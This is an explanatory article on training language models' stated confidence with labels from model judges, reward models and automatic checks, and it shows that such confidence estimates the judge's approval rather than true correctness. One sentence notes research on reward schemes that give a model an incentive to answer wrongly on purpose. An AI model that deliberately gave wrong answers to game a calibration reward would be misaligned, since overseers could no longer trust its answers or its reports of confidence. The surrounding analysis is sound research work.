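# Confidence trained on a model judge's verdicts: whose uncertainty is learned

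## What is trained confidence, and who decides whether an answer was correct?

A language model can give a number for how likely its answer is to be correct. Asked for the capital of Australia, it might reply "Canberra" and add "97%". That number is the model's confidence (written q), and researchers call it verbalized confidence when it appears in the output as words or figures. Developers produce trained confidence by having the model answer many questions, checking which answers were correct, and adjusting the model until its numbers fit the outcomes. They can check a trivia answer against a list of accepted answers. No such list exists for a medical explanation or a page of history, so developers increasingly have a second language model, the judge, decide whether the answer was correct.

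A model's confidence also shows in the probabilities it assigns to each successive piece of text and in behaviour such as hedging or refusing, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) notes. But users and most downstream software see only the finished text, so the stated number matters. That number needs its own training because the stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant tend to make its confidence less reliable, even where they improve its answers, according to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points to one cause in models trained to reason, which is that the usual reward is the same for a lucky guess as for a well-founded answer, and no lower for a confident error than for an abstention.

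### Measuring confidence

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often its answers are correct. For example, when it states 80%, it should be right 80% of the time. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, not of a single answer. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, stating 90% on 60 of them and 50% on the other 40. If 42 of the 60 and 20 of the 40 are correct, the 50% figure is accurate, but the 90% figure is 20 points too high because only 70% of those answers were correct.

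Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses this into one number. To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share correct, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. Here that gives 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12. The result depends on the choice of bin borders. A model can also score zero without distinguishing good answers from bad, for example by assigning 62% confidence to every one of these 100 answers, 62 of which are correct.

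The Brier score is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (qᵢ − yᵢ)²

where N is the number of answers and yᵢ is 1 if the label on answer i is "correct" and 0 if it is "wrong". A correct answer at 90% costs 0.01 and a wrong one costs 0.81. Over the 100 answers the score is (42 × 0.01 + 18 × 0.81 + 40 × 0.25) / 100 = 0.25, and lower is better. For a sense of scale, someone who guesses among four options and honestly says 25% can expect 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. Five of the fifteen frontier models that ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested in *Confidence Bench*, a set of 200 four-option questions, did worse than that guesser.

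AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer carries a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. Only the order of the numbers enters into it, so AUROC measures ranking and not calibration. The same 100 answers show the difference:

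| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on 60 answers, 50% on 40 | 0.12 | 0.250 | 0.60 |
| 70% on the same 60, 50% on 40 | 0 | 0.226 | 0.60 |
| 62% on all 100 | 0 | 0.236 | 0.50 |

Replacing "90%" with "70%" fixes the calibration completely but doesn't change the AUROC. A good AUROC is therefore no evidence that answers given with 90% confidence are correct 90% of the time. The Brier score depends on both calibration and separation, which is why the second row has a better score than the third even though both are perfectly calibrated. Ranking models by Brier score is therefore not strictly the same as ranking them by calibration.

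### What a scoring rule rewards

The Brier score can also serve as a training signal because it is a proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probabilities from which the outcome is drawn, and strictly proper if no other forecast does as well. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces the idea's development in the 1970s for weather forecasting, economics and psychology, where researchers wanted people to report their real opinions.

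The algebra is short. Let a label come out "correct" with probability s. A model that states q then expects a penalty of

s(1 − q)² + (1 − s)q² = (q − s)² + s(1 − s)

The last term does not depend on q, so the average penalty is smallest at q = s. With s = 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 70% and 0.25 for stating either 50% or 90%. A penalty equal to the plain distance between q and the label would not have this property. Its average at s = 0.7 would be 0.7 − 0.4q, which is smallest when the model claims certainty (q = 1).

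A proper scoring rule determines only which confidence is optimal, so how close a trained model gets to it has to be measured. When Damani and colleagues added a Brier term to the reward, expected calibration error on the question set used for training was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model rewarded only for correctness. On six other question sets, the error averaged 0.21 with the Brier term and 0.46 without it.

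A model that minimises the penalty perfectly learns to report s, the probability of the label. The algebra holds whatever produced the label, and whether or not the label is true.

### Who marks the answers

True correctness here means whether an answer is in fact correct, as careful human checking or a formal check would find, and p is the probability that it is correct. Every label used in practice is a stand-in for true correctness.

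The simplest automatic check is exact match, where a program compares the answer with a reference list, letter for letter. It rarely accepts a wrong answer but often rejects a correct one. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, had people check 141 answers to open questions. Exact match had accepted none of the 26 wrong answers but had rejected 48 of the 115 correct ones, or 42%. Accepting any answer that contains a reference phrase reduced the wrongly rejected answers to 19 but also accepted two wrong ones. The reference list can also be mistaken. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) describes a reference that credits the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, so the correct answer, eight, is marked wrong. Another label rejected "Hazell" because the list had "James Hazell". For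 the study of confidence, these errors are worse than ordinary noise, because a correct answer given with 99% confidence but marked wrong looks exactly like overconfidence.

Labels are much better when a program can check an answer's substance instead of its spelling. Math-verify, the software Damani and colleagues used for mathematics, applies rules to decide whether two expressions are equivalent. Unit tests can check code, and proof checkers can check formal proofs. Outside such fields, people have to read the answers. They can handle paraphrases and outdated reference answers, but not infallibly. When two annotators labelled 400 answers for Feng and colleagues, a third had to settle 44 disagreements. The greater obstacle is that a model in training produces new answers at every step, faster than any team of experts can label them.

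*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) explains why free text is hard to mark. Every question has a set of correct answers, and marking a response means deciding whether it belongs to that set. If the set has only one member, comparing strings is enough. In ordinary language, the same answer can be phrased in too many ways to list, so the marker has to recognise meaning.

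A reference-based judge does this with a list of accepted answers in front of it. The prompt in *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) is typical: it tells the judge to compare meaning, to ignore length and phrases such as "I'm pretty sure", and to return 1 or 0. This works well when the list is sound. On hard mathematics problems, Chandak and colleagues measured agreement with rule-based marking by Scott's π, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when two markers always agree. The model DeepSeek v3 reached 0.98 with the reference answer and 0.72 without it, and a model several hundred times smaller reached 0.97 with the reference. (The advantage is not universal. If the task is to draw any graph that contains a cycle, checking the drawing is easier than matching it to someone else's.)

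A judge that relies on a reference can also mark a correct answer wrong because the reference omits it. Feng and colleagues collected 26 answers that were incorrect according to reference-based labels but correct according to human annotators. Judges that saw only the references gave these answers average scores of about 0.3 out of 1, while judges with retrieved facts gave 0.65 to 0.78. However, *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that judges often depart from a reference that conflicts with what they learned in training. The researchers in that experiment had deliberately swapped the references, sometimes for implausible ones.

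A reference-free judge has no list of reference answers, so it relies on its own knowledge or on evidence it retrieves. Developers tend to use one for long answers, because a page can mix true and false statements and a single verdict doesn't show which are which. In *LoVeC* (2025), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained models to put a confidence from 0 to 10 after each sentence. Every sentence needed a label, which a verification model supplied after reading evidence relevant to the question. The training treated the verification model's scores as ground truth. Evidence doesn't always settle whether a statement is true, however. In a small audit of generated biographies, *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* found that the evidence supported 83 claims, contradicted five and was inconclusive for 12.

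Reward models supply the last kind of label. Developers train them on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other, and the models output a score for quality. In the usual set-up, the difference between two scores determines how likely people are to prefer one answer over the other, so adding five to every score would leave those probabilities unchanged. A score of 3.2 by itself therefore doesn't indicate how likely an answer is to be correct, and a developer has to convert it before using it as a target for confidence.

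Using a language model to mark answers is often reasonable. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) compared seven automatic marking methods against human labels on 450 answers, and the methods that used a language model agreed best with the human labels. They still advise checking any judge against human labels before using it on a new task. Common practice is less strict. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most pipelines either treat the judge's output as ground truth or adjust it with rules of thumb.

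### When the judge shares the mistake

In 2021 Lin, Hilton and Evans published *TruthfulQA*, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. When asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, answered that you may develop arthritis. Lin and colleagues call this an imitative falsehood, a false answer that we should expect from a model that has learned human writing well.

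Suppose a model gives this false answer with 60% confidence, and the judge, which was trained on much the same writing and has no reference answer, marks it correct. The Brier penalty is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. At 95% confidence the penalty would have been 0.0025, so training pushes the confidence up. If the judge had marked the answer incorrect, the penalty would have been 0.36 at 60% and about 0.90 at 95%, so training would have pushed the confidence down. The judge's mistake therefore makes the model more confident in a false answer, even though the evidence for that answer hasn't changed.

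The judge's behavior in this case is hypothetical, but measurements make it plausible. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had four small open-weight models rate answers of known correctness from three benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, on a scale from 1 to 5. The judges gave wrong answers an average of 1.60 when they had the answer key and 2.32 when they didn't. Without the key, the share of correct answers rated 4 or 5 also fell from 97.5% to 73.3%. A judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones can therefore depend a good deal on having the key. But the ratings are averaged over all kinds of wrong answers, and the judges had at most nine billion parameters, so the results don't show how often a strong judge would endorse a given myth.

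### Whose uncertainty?

*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) separates confidence, which concerns one specific answer, from uncertainty, which it treats as the instability of a model's beliefs across all the answers it might give. When a judge decides whether an answer was correct, "uncertainty" about a single answer can mean several things.

A confidence of 60% can mean the answering model is uncertain about the truth. The knuckle claim is already true or false, so the 60% reflects the limits of what the model knows or can work out. Users read the number this way.

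Uncertainty can mean how unsure the judge is that a claim is true. A judge might give a claim a 55% probability of being true but be instructed to answer only 1 or 0. It then returns 1, and the label doesn't record that uncertainty.

It can also mean the answering model's uncertainty about the judge's verdict. If that uncertain judge returns 1 every time, its approval probability (written m) is 100%, and a model trained on its verdicts can predict them with certainty even though both models are uncertain about arthritis. Conversely, Feng and colleagues found that judges sometimes score the same answer differently on a second run, so even a model that could always tell whether an answer was correct could not be certain of the verdict. A proper scoring rule with labels from a judge rewards accurate forecasts of the verdict, but the user reads the forecast as the probability that the answer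 is correct.

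## How do a judge's scores become confidence targets?

A judge's verdict on the knuckle claim has no effect until a training method turns it into a target, a number that the model's confidence should move towards. Methods differ in how they build the target and in what issues the verdict. The judge can also change between training and testing. For example, a program that compares strings may label the training answers while a language model grades the final test.

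### Rewards that accept any verdict

In reinforcement learning, a model tries out responses, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Damani and colleagues call their version RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons about a question, gives an answer, lists what might be wrong with it and ends with a confidence between 0 and 1. A checking function then returns y = 1 if it counts the answer as correct and y = 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

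R = y − (q − y)²

A correct answer given with 90% confidence receives a reward of 0.99, and a wrong answer with the same confidence receives −0.81. The model writes 32 responses to each question. The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), then raises the probability of responses whose reward is above the average for that group and lowers the probability of the others.

Suppose the checking function returns 1 with probability s. A model that states q = s has an expected reward of s − s(1 − s) = s². It therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to pass the check and stating that probability. Damani and colleagues prove this for any signal that is either 1 or 0, so a model judge could supply the signal without changing the formula.

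They trained with rule-based checks, however. Their main training set came from HotpotQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions with accompanying passages, and a program checked whether each answer exactly matched the reference. They had removed one or both of the passages needed to answer two thirds of the 20,000 questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. For mathematics, they used math-verify and kept only problems with numerical answers, because checking errors can make training unstable. The RLCR model's calibration error on mathematics was 0.10, compared with 0.26 for a model rewarded only for correctness. The reward mattered more than the written list of doubts. On HotpotQA, a model trained for correctness that also wrote such a list had a calibration error of 0.34, while the RLCR model had an error of 0.09 without one.

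Testing did use a language model as a judge. In the comparison with the correctness-only model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct decided which answers were correct on four of the six other question sets. It saw the question, the reference answer and the tested model's final answer, and replied yes or no. Small judges can do this well when the answers are short and the references are sound, so the comparison is probably reliable.

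Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, replace the Brier penalty with a logarithmic reward:

R = ln q if the answer passes the check, and ln(1 − q) if it fails

The expected logarithmic reward is s ln q + (1 − s) ln(1 − q). Its slope, s/q − (1 − s)/(1 − q), is zero at q = s, so the best confidence is the same as under the Brier score. The two rules differ in how they penalize false certainty. When an answer is wrong, going from 90% to 99% confidence raises the Brier penalty from 0.81 to 0.98 but doubles the logarithmic penalty, from 2.3 to 4.6. At 100% the logarithmic penalty is infinite, so Bani-Harouni and colleagues cap the confidence just below that.

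Each training step also has two parts. The model first writes its answer, which training then treats as fixed. It then rates its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. Only this number earns a reward, so the model isn't rewarded for changing its answers. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, accuracy stayed at 63% while calibration error fell from 0.346 to 0.023 and AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86. The improvement in calibration carried over to medical exam questions, where the error fell from 0.448 to 0.115, but not to commonsense questions, where it was 0.282 before training and 0.293 after.

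The TriviaQA labels came from counting shared words. Each answer received an F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the share of its words that appear in the reference and the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. An answer passed if it scored above 0.5. "Hazell" scores 0.67 against the reference "James Hazell" and passes, whereas exact match would wrongly reject it. But "Queen Elizabeth I" also scores 0.67 against "Queen Elizabeth II", so it passes despite being wrong. Labels can therefore contain systematic false acceptances even when no language model assigns them.

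Bani-Harouni and colleagues suggest that a model judge or a reward model could do the checking instead, but they did not try it. Switching to a judge that answers yes or no would be trivial, but a reward model's score would first need to be converted.

### Fine-tuning on GPT-4o's verdicts

With RLCR and Rewarding Doubt, the model states one number per response and gets feedback on that number alone. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, use ordinary supervised training to give feedback on every possible number at once. The model answers a question and then reaches the point where it has to write its confidence. ConfTuner reads off the probability wᵢ that the model would write each whole number i from 0 to 100, and computes

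L = Σ wᵢ (y − i/100)²

Li and colleagues call this the tokenized Brier score. If the answer is wrong and the model would write "90" with probability 0.7 and "50" with probability 0.3, the loss is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.64. Moving all the probability to "50" would reduce the loss to 0.25. Over many answers, the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to s, which is 67 if two thirds of such answers are labeled "correct".

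The method needed only 2,000 questions with one answer each, and training took four minutes on four graphics processors. SaySelf, an earlier method in the same comparison, sampled 100 answers for each of 90,000 questions to estimate confidence from how often the answers agreed.

Li and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether answers were correct on HotpotQA, which was also their training set. They mention no other way of labelling the training answers, so GPT-4o presumably labelled those too. They criticise earlier methods for taking confidence targets from a model's judgement, because this introduces the model's bias. Their own method, ConfTuner, needs only a verdict on whether the answer is correct, not an estimate of confidence. But if GPT-4o gives that verdict, its bias can still affect training.

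The results for Llama-3.1-8B allow a rough check because GPT-4o graded only two of the five test sets. The researchers graded the other three by extracting each final answer and comparing it with the reference.

| Test set | Who or what graded the answers | Calibration error before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | GPT-4o | 0.480 | 0.041 |
| TruthfulQA | GPT-4o | 0.377 | 0.196 |
| TriviaQA | comparison with reference | 0.190 | 0.039 |
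| GSM8K (school mathematics) | comparison with reference | 0.190 | 0.128 |
| StrategyQA (implicit reasoning) | comparison with reference | 0.147 | 0.139 |

The large gain on TriviaQA shows that the model learned something beyond GPT-4o's habits as a grader. The table can't show how much of the HotpotQA gain came from those habits, because the test sets also differ in subject and difficulty. Results also varied by model, and Qwen2.5-7B still had an error of 0.421 on HotpotQA after the same kind of training.

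In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained a Llama model to attach confidence to answers written by GPT-4o. On HotpotQA, the Llama model's calibration error was 0.111, compared with 0.261 when GPT-4o stated its own confidence. Under the grading procedure they describe, GPT-4o was grading its own answers in this experiment.

### Training on a reward model's scores

Reward models were an early source of confidence targets. They can score any answer, including one to a question with no reference. Tao, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When to Trust LLMs*, built a method called CONQORD on this idea. They first trained a reward model on the Helpful & Harmless dataset, in which people had chosen the better of two responses. Training penalises the reward model by

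−ln σ(R_better − R_worse)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

Next comes reinforcement learning. The language model answers a batch of questions and attaches a confidence qᵢ to each answer, and the reward model gives each answer a score Rᵢ. Tao and colleagues then compute an order-preserving reward for each answer by comparing it with all the others in the batch:

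Aᵢ = Σⱼ (qᵢ − qⱼ)(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)

A pair adds to the reward if the answer with the higher score also has the higher confidence, and subtracts from it if the order is reversed. The total reward is Rᵢ + 0.4Aᵢ, so the model is rewarded both for better answers and for confidence that follows the scores.

This looks like a sensible way to avoid treating a score as a probability. But the formula has an awkward property, which appears when one collects the terms that contain qᵢ. In a batch of n answers with average score R̄,

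Aᵢ = n(Rᵢ − R̄)qᵢ − Σⱼ qⱼ(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)

The second part doesn't depend on qᵢ, so the reward is a straight line in qᵢ. If the answer's score is above average, the line slopes upwards and the best confidence is 100%. If the score is below average, the line slopes downwards and the best confidence is 0%. Suppose four answers have scores of 3.0, 2.5, 1.0 and −0.5, which average 1.5. The slopes are 6, 4, −2 and −8, so the best confidence is 100% for both of the first two answers and 0% for the other two.

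Even when a model can't predict the judge's score exactly, its expected reward is still linear in the confidence it states. If it expects a score even slightly above average, it maximizes that reward by stating 100% confidence. Under the Brier score, a model that thinks an answer is slightly more likely to be correct than not would do best to state a confidence only slightly above 50%.

The scores aren't tied to a rate of correct answers either. Doubling every score doubles Aᵢ but doesn't change which answers should get 100%. An answer's target does depend on the other answers in its batch. In a weaker batch with an average of 0.5, the target for the answer that scored 1.0 would move from the bottom of the scale to the top. The scores also reflect which responses people found more helpful or less harmful, and correctness is only one part of that.

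In the TruthfulQA test, Tao and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the answers with reference answers. Correlation here means the Pearson correlation between confidence and correctness, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one.

| Model | Calibration error before | After | Correlation before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.633 | 0.186 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.589 | 0.494 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
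| Mistral 7B | 0.338 | 0.023 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Zephyr 7B | 0.213 | 0.147 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

Mistral's calibration error is close to zero, but its confidence is a poor guide to which answers are right. It answered 33% of the questions correctly, so it could have reached a calibration error of zero by stating 33% confidence every time.

A correlation of 0.15 allows slightly more than that. For example, a model could state 40% confidence on half of its answers and 26% on the other half, and be right exactly that often. Its calibration error would be zero, its correlation 0.15 and its AUROC 0.58. Its stated confidence would give little help to a user deciding which answers to double-check.

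The Mistral result is also hard to attribute to the order-preserving reward itself. A model that fully optimised this reward would state only 0% or 100% confidence. With one third of its answers correct and a correlation of 0.15, its calibration error would be above 0.3. Mistral must have stopped far short of the optimum, with most of its stated confidence near its actual success rate, possibly because training also penalised it for drifting from its original behaviour. Llama-2 13B remained badly calibrated after the same procedure, so the method does not guarantee good calibration.

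The reward model can also take the stated confidence as input along with the answer. Tao and colleagues tried this first. They took responses that people had preferred or rejected, attached confidences such as 0.9 or 0.1, and trained a reward model to favour high confidence on the preferred responses and low confidence on the rejected ones. Calibration improved, but the answers became less accurate. Bani-Harouni and colleagues later tested two such methods, PPO-M and PPO-C, on TriviaQA. The calibration errors were 0.326 and 0.361, about the same as the untrained model's 0.346.

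### Confidence for each sentence of a long answer

In LoVeC, Zhang and colleagues train a model to put a confidence from 0 to 10 after every sentence. The labels come from a grader model that reads evidence and rates each sentence's veracity from 0 ("completely incorrect") to 10 ("completely correct"). The training questions concern people, places and other things that users had asked chatbots about, and the evidence for them is the top ten Google results.

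Zhang and colleagues turn these ratings into targets in two ways. One uses GRPO and a logarithmic reward. Dividing the rating by ten gives a number f between 0 and 1, and the reward for a sentence rises with

f ln q + (1 − f) ln(1 − q)

With f equal to 1 or 0, this is the logarithmic reward of Rewarding Doubt. With a rating of 7 it is highest at q = 0.7, and if the model can't foresee the rating, the best confidence is the average rating it should expect. (The published code also raises the reward to the power of 1.5, which bends the rule a little. A sentence with an 80% chance of a 10 and a 20% chance of a 0 would do best at about 82%.)

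This makes the meaning of the trained number ambiguous, because the target combines how likely a sentence is to be true with how much of it is true. The grader's instructions assign ratings from 4 to 6 to sentences that mix accurate and inaccurate information. A sentence with a correct birthplace and an incorrect birth year might get a 5 even if the grader is certain about both facts. But the answering model's instructions define the number as its certainty that the sentence is factually correct. By that definition, a model certain that the birth year is wrong should output 0, but training pushes it towards 5.

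The other way is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of texts to make one more likely relative to the other. The model writes an answer without confidence numbers, and the grader rates each sentence. In the preferred text, each sentence carries its rating as its confidence. The rejected text has the same sentences with random other numbers, so for a sentence rated 9, an 8 is as likely to appear there as a 0. The model learns to reproduce the grader's ratings, with no scoring rule involved.

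The DPO and GRPO versions have different graders. GPT-4o rated the sentences for DPO, since this could be done once, in advance. GRPO needs ratings for new answers throughout training, which would have been too expensive with GPT-4o, so Zhang and colleagues used a frozen copy of the model they were training. The copy was given the evidence to read, but otherwise the model learned its confidence from an earlier version of itself.

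GPT-4o with evidence graded the long-answer tests for both versions. Zhang and colleagues measured calibration error with a variant for graded labels and also computed the rank correlation between confidence and rating. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct when it had to put confidence on a fixed text:

| Method | Who rated the training sentences | Calibration error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
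| Original model, prompted | no training | 0.060 | 0.09 |
| LUQ | no training | 0.215 | 0.57 |
| LoVeC with GRPO | frozen copy of the model | 0.025 | 0.57 |
| LoVeC with DPO | GPT-4o | 0.050 | 0.60 |
| LoVeC with DPO | Llama-3-8B | 0.098 | 0.58 |

LUQ samples several answers and measures how far they agree. It ranks sentences about as well as LoVeC, but its numbers are poorly calibrated and it takes about 20 times as long. As with Mistral, the original model has a small calibration error but almost no ability to tell good sentences from bad ones.

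The last two rows differ only in which model rated the training sentences. Using the smaller grader doubled the calibration error against GPT-4o's ratings but barely worsened the ranking. The version trained with GRPO also used the small model's ratings and had the lowest error, so the grader is not all that matters. When the models wrote their own text instead of rating a fixed one, GRPO instead had a higher error (0.082) than DPO with GPT-4o's ratings (0.054).

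To see whether GPT-4o's ratings can be trusted, Zhang and colleagues had two people rate 312 sentences using the same instructions. The rank correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and the average of the two people's ratings was 0.88, close to the 0.91 between the two people. This is good evidence that GPT-4o ranks sentences much as people do, but it doesn't show whether its ratings are too high or too low. If GPT-4o had rated every sentence two points too high, the rank correlation would have been the same, but a model trained on the ratings would have become overconfident.

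### Probes

Confidence can be read from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing an answer, instead of from its text. A probe is a small classifier that uses these activations to estimate the probability that the answer is correct. In the simplest case, it takes a weighted sum of the activations and passes the result through the logistic function. Researchers collect answers, label them and adjust the weights until the output predicts the labels. The usual loss is logarithmic, so a perfect probe would output s, the probability that the answer is labeled correct.

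Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, used a model's verdicts as targets for training a probe. They collected long answers to factual prompts, including some from a set called LongFact, and had a language model with web search check the names, dates and citations and label the parts that were made up. The probe learned to predict these labels from the answering model's activations. Because it cannot search the web itself, the probe estimates what the labelling model's search would have found and how that model would have interpreted the results.

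Other researchers have compared probes with stated confidence. On TriviaQA, with labels from word overlap, Bani-Harouni and colleagues measured a calibration error of 0.019 for a probe and 0.023 for Rewarding Doubt. On unfamiliar questions from the medical exam, the probe did worse, with an error of 0.210 against 0.115. Damani and colleagues trained a linear probe on exact-match labels, and its error also rose, from 0.10 on HotpotQA to 0.38 on other datasets. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the model's last layer using HotpotQA. Its average error over five test sets was 0.131 at best, compared with 0.108 for ConfTuner. A probe can therefore fit its training labels closely, whatever their source, and still be poorly calibrated on other datasets.

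### Which designs are in use, and who issues their verdicts

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) splits a confidence reward into a pair of functions and an evaluator. One function sets the reward at each confidence for a correct answer, and the other sets it for a wrong answer. The evaluator determines which function applies. RLCR, Rewarding Doubt and many variants fit this description.

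Tan and colleagues show that several proper scoring rules with the same optimum penalize near misses differently. In one of their schemes, an answer with stated confidence q earns q if it is correct and q + ln(1 − q) if it is wrong. If an answer has a 70% chance of passing, stating 90% lowers the expected reward by 0.13 and stating 50% lowers it by 0.05, whereas both lower it by 0.04 under the Brier score. A model that can't reach the optimum under this scheme will therefore tend to understate its confidence. Other schemes lean towards overconfidence. Tan and colleagues also work out which schemes give a model an incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. For the evaluator, they simply assume that every question has a well-defined set of correct answers, which open-ended questions often lack.

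Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, chose five reinforcement learning methods as representative of current practice. RLCR and three newer methods, CoCA, DCPO and C3RL, train the answer and the confidence together. The fifth, a two-stage form of Rewarding Doubt, first rewards correct answers to teach the model to reason, then trains only its confidence. For all five, an automatic verifier compared the answers with known correct ones.

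The main obstacle that Wang and colleagues identify is that, before training, the three models they examined almost always stated high confidence, with fewer than 5% of responses below 50%. Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence levels that the model tries, so a model may never state 30% on a question where that would earn a higher reward than 90%. When they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its calibration error fell but its AUROC did not improve. Its success rate was 39.1% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. A trained model can thus fail to reach s even when every label is correct, so errors in its confidence don't by themselves show that the judge is bad.

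Their remedy is to fine-tune the model on a wider range of confidence targets before reinforcement learning begins. For each question, the model writes 50 answers. The target for each answer is the average of its own label (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) and the share of the 50 that passed. If 30 passed, correct answers get a target of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3, and the average over all 50 is still 0.6. With a model judge in place of the verifier, the share that passed would estimate m, the approval probability.

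The pipelines differ most in where their labels came from:

| Method | Source | Verdicts in training | Verdicts in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | Damani and colleagues | exact match or math-verify | the same, plus Llama-3.1-8B with references on four sets |
| Rewarding Doubt | Bani-Harouni and colleagues | word overlap with references | word overlap or exact match |
| ConfTuner | Li and colleagues | probably GPT-4o | GPT-4o on two sets, comparison with references on three |
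| CONQORD | Tao and colleagues | reward model trained on human preferences | GPT-4 with references |
| LoVeC with GRPO | Zhang and colleagues | frozen copy of the model, with evidence | GPT-4o with evidence |
| LoVeC with DPO | Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o with evidence | GPT-4o with evidence |

RLCR and Rewarding Doubt have the clearest mathematical guarantees, but their published training runs used rule-based labels. Their results show that a model can learn to predict a label well. Direct evidence about a judge's labels has to come from LoVeC, probes such as those of Obeso and colleagues, and probably ConfTuner. CONQORD provides weaker evidence, because its reward would have favoured extreme confidence even if every score had been accurate. In the DPO version of LoVeC, and probably in ConfTuner on HotpotQA, the same model labelled the training answers and graded the test, so a low calibration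 error means that the trained model has learned to predict its grader.

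## What quantity does the trained confidence estimate?

A model that has learned to predict its grader perfectly states a confidence for each answer. To find that number, suppose that training changes only the confidence, not the answers, as in Rewarding Doubt. Let c be 1 if an answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and let v be 1 if the judge marks it correct and 0 if it doesn't.

Once the answer is written, c is settled, and so is v if the judge always treats the same text in the same way. So the probabilities that matter are conditional on what the answering model can detect, meaning the question, the answer and whatever it knows about either. Call this information I. Then

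p = P(c = 1 | I) and m = P(v = 1 | I)

A proper scoring rule rewards the model for stating the probability of the label, which here is the judge's verdict. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) restates the general result that, for a large family of losses including squared error, the prediction with the lowest expected loss is the mean of the labels. When each label is 1 or 0, that mean is the probability that the label is 1.

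The trained confidence therefore estimates m, the share of answers the judge would accept among all those that look like this one to the answering model. True correctness affects m only by influencing the verdicts. Bani-Harouni and colleagues define perfect calibration in the same terms, requiring that the checking function, whatever it is, accept 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence.

### A judge with constant error rates

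A judge can accept an answer in two ways. The answer is correct and the judge doesn't falsely reject it, or the answer is wrong and the judge falsely accepts it. Adding the two probabilities gives

m = (1 − r)p + a(1 − p) = a + (1 − a − r)p

where a is the false acceptance rate and r the false rejection rate. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove this for any process that flips yes-or-no labels, including one whose rates differ from item to item. The simplest case is a judge whose errors depend only on whether the answer is correct. With a = 0.2 and r = 0.1, the formula becomes m = 0.2 + 0.7p:

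| Probability that the answer is correct (p) | Best confidence (m) | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | +0.20 |
| 0.30 | 0.41 | +0.11 |
| 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.83 | −0.07 |
| 1 | 0.90 | −0.10 |

The difference is a(1 − p) − rp. False acceptances raise the confidence and false rejections lower it, and the two effects cancel at p = a/(a + r), which is 0.67 here. The model is overconfident when p is below this value and underconfident when p is above it. If the judge's error rates were a tenth as large, the effects would cancel at the same p, but the errors would shift the confidence by at most 0.02.

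Average confidence can be close to overall accuracy even when confidence in individual answers is miscalibrated. Suppose half of a model's answers have p = 0.3 and half have p = 0.9, so that 60% are correct. The trained confidence is 11 points too high on the first half and 7 points too low on the second. It averages 62%, only 2 points above the true accuracy, but its calibration error against true correctness is 0.09.

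The ranking of answers survives, because the difference between two confidences is always 0.7 times the difference between the two true probabilities. The AUROC against true correctness is then what it would have been with perfect labels. Cut-offs do not survive. A user who relies only on answers with more than 90% confidence will never find one, even among answers the model knows to be correct, and a user who discards everything below 20% will discard nothing. (A developer who knew a and r could invert the formula, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) does for a model's overall accuracy.)

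### Errors that depend on the answer

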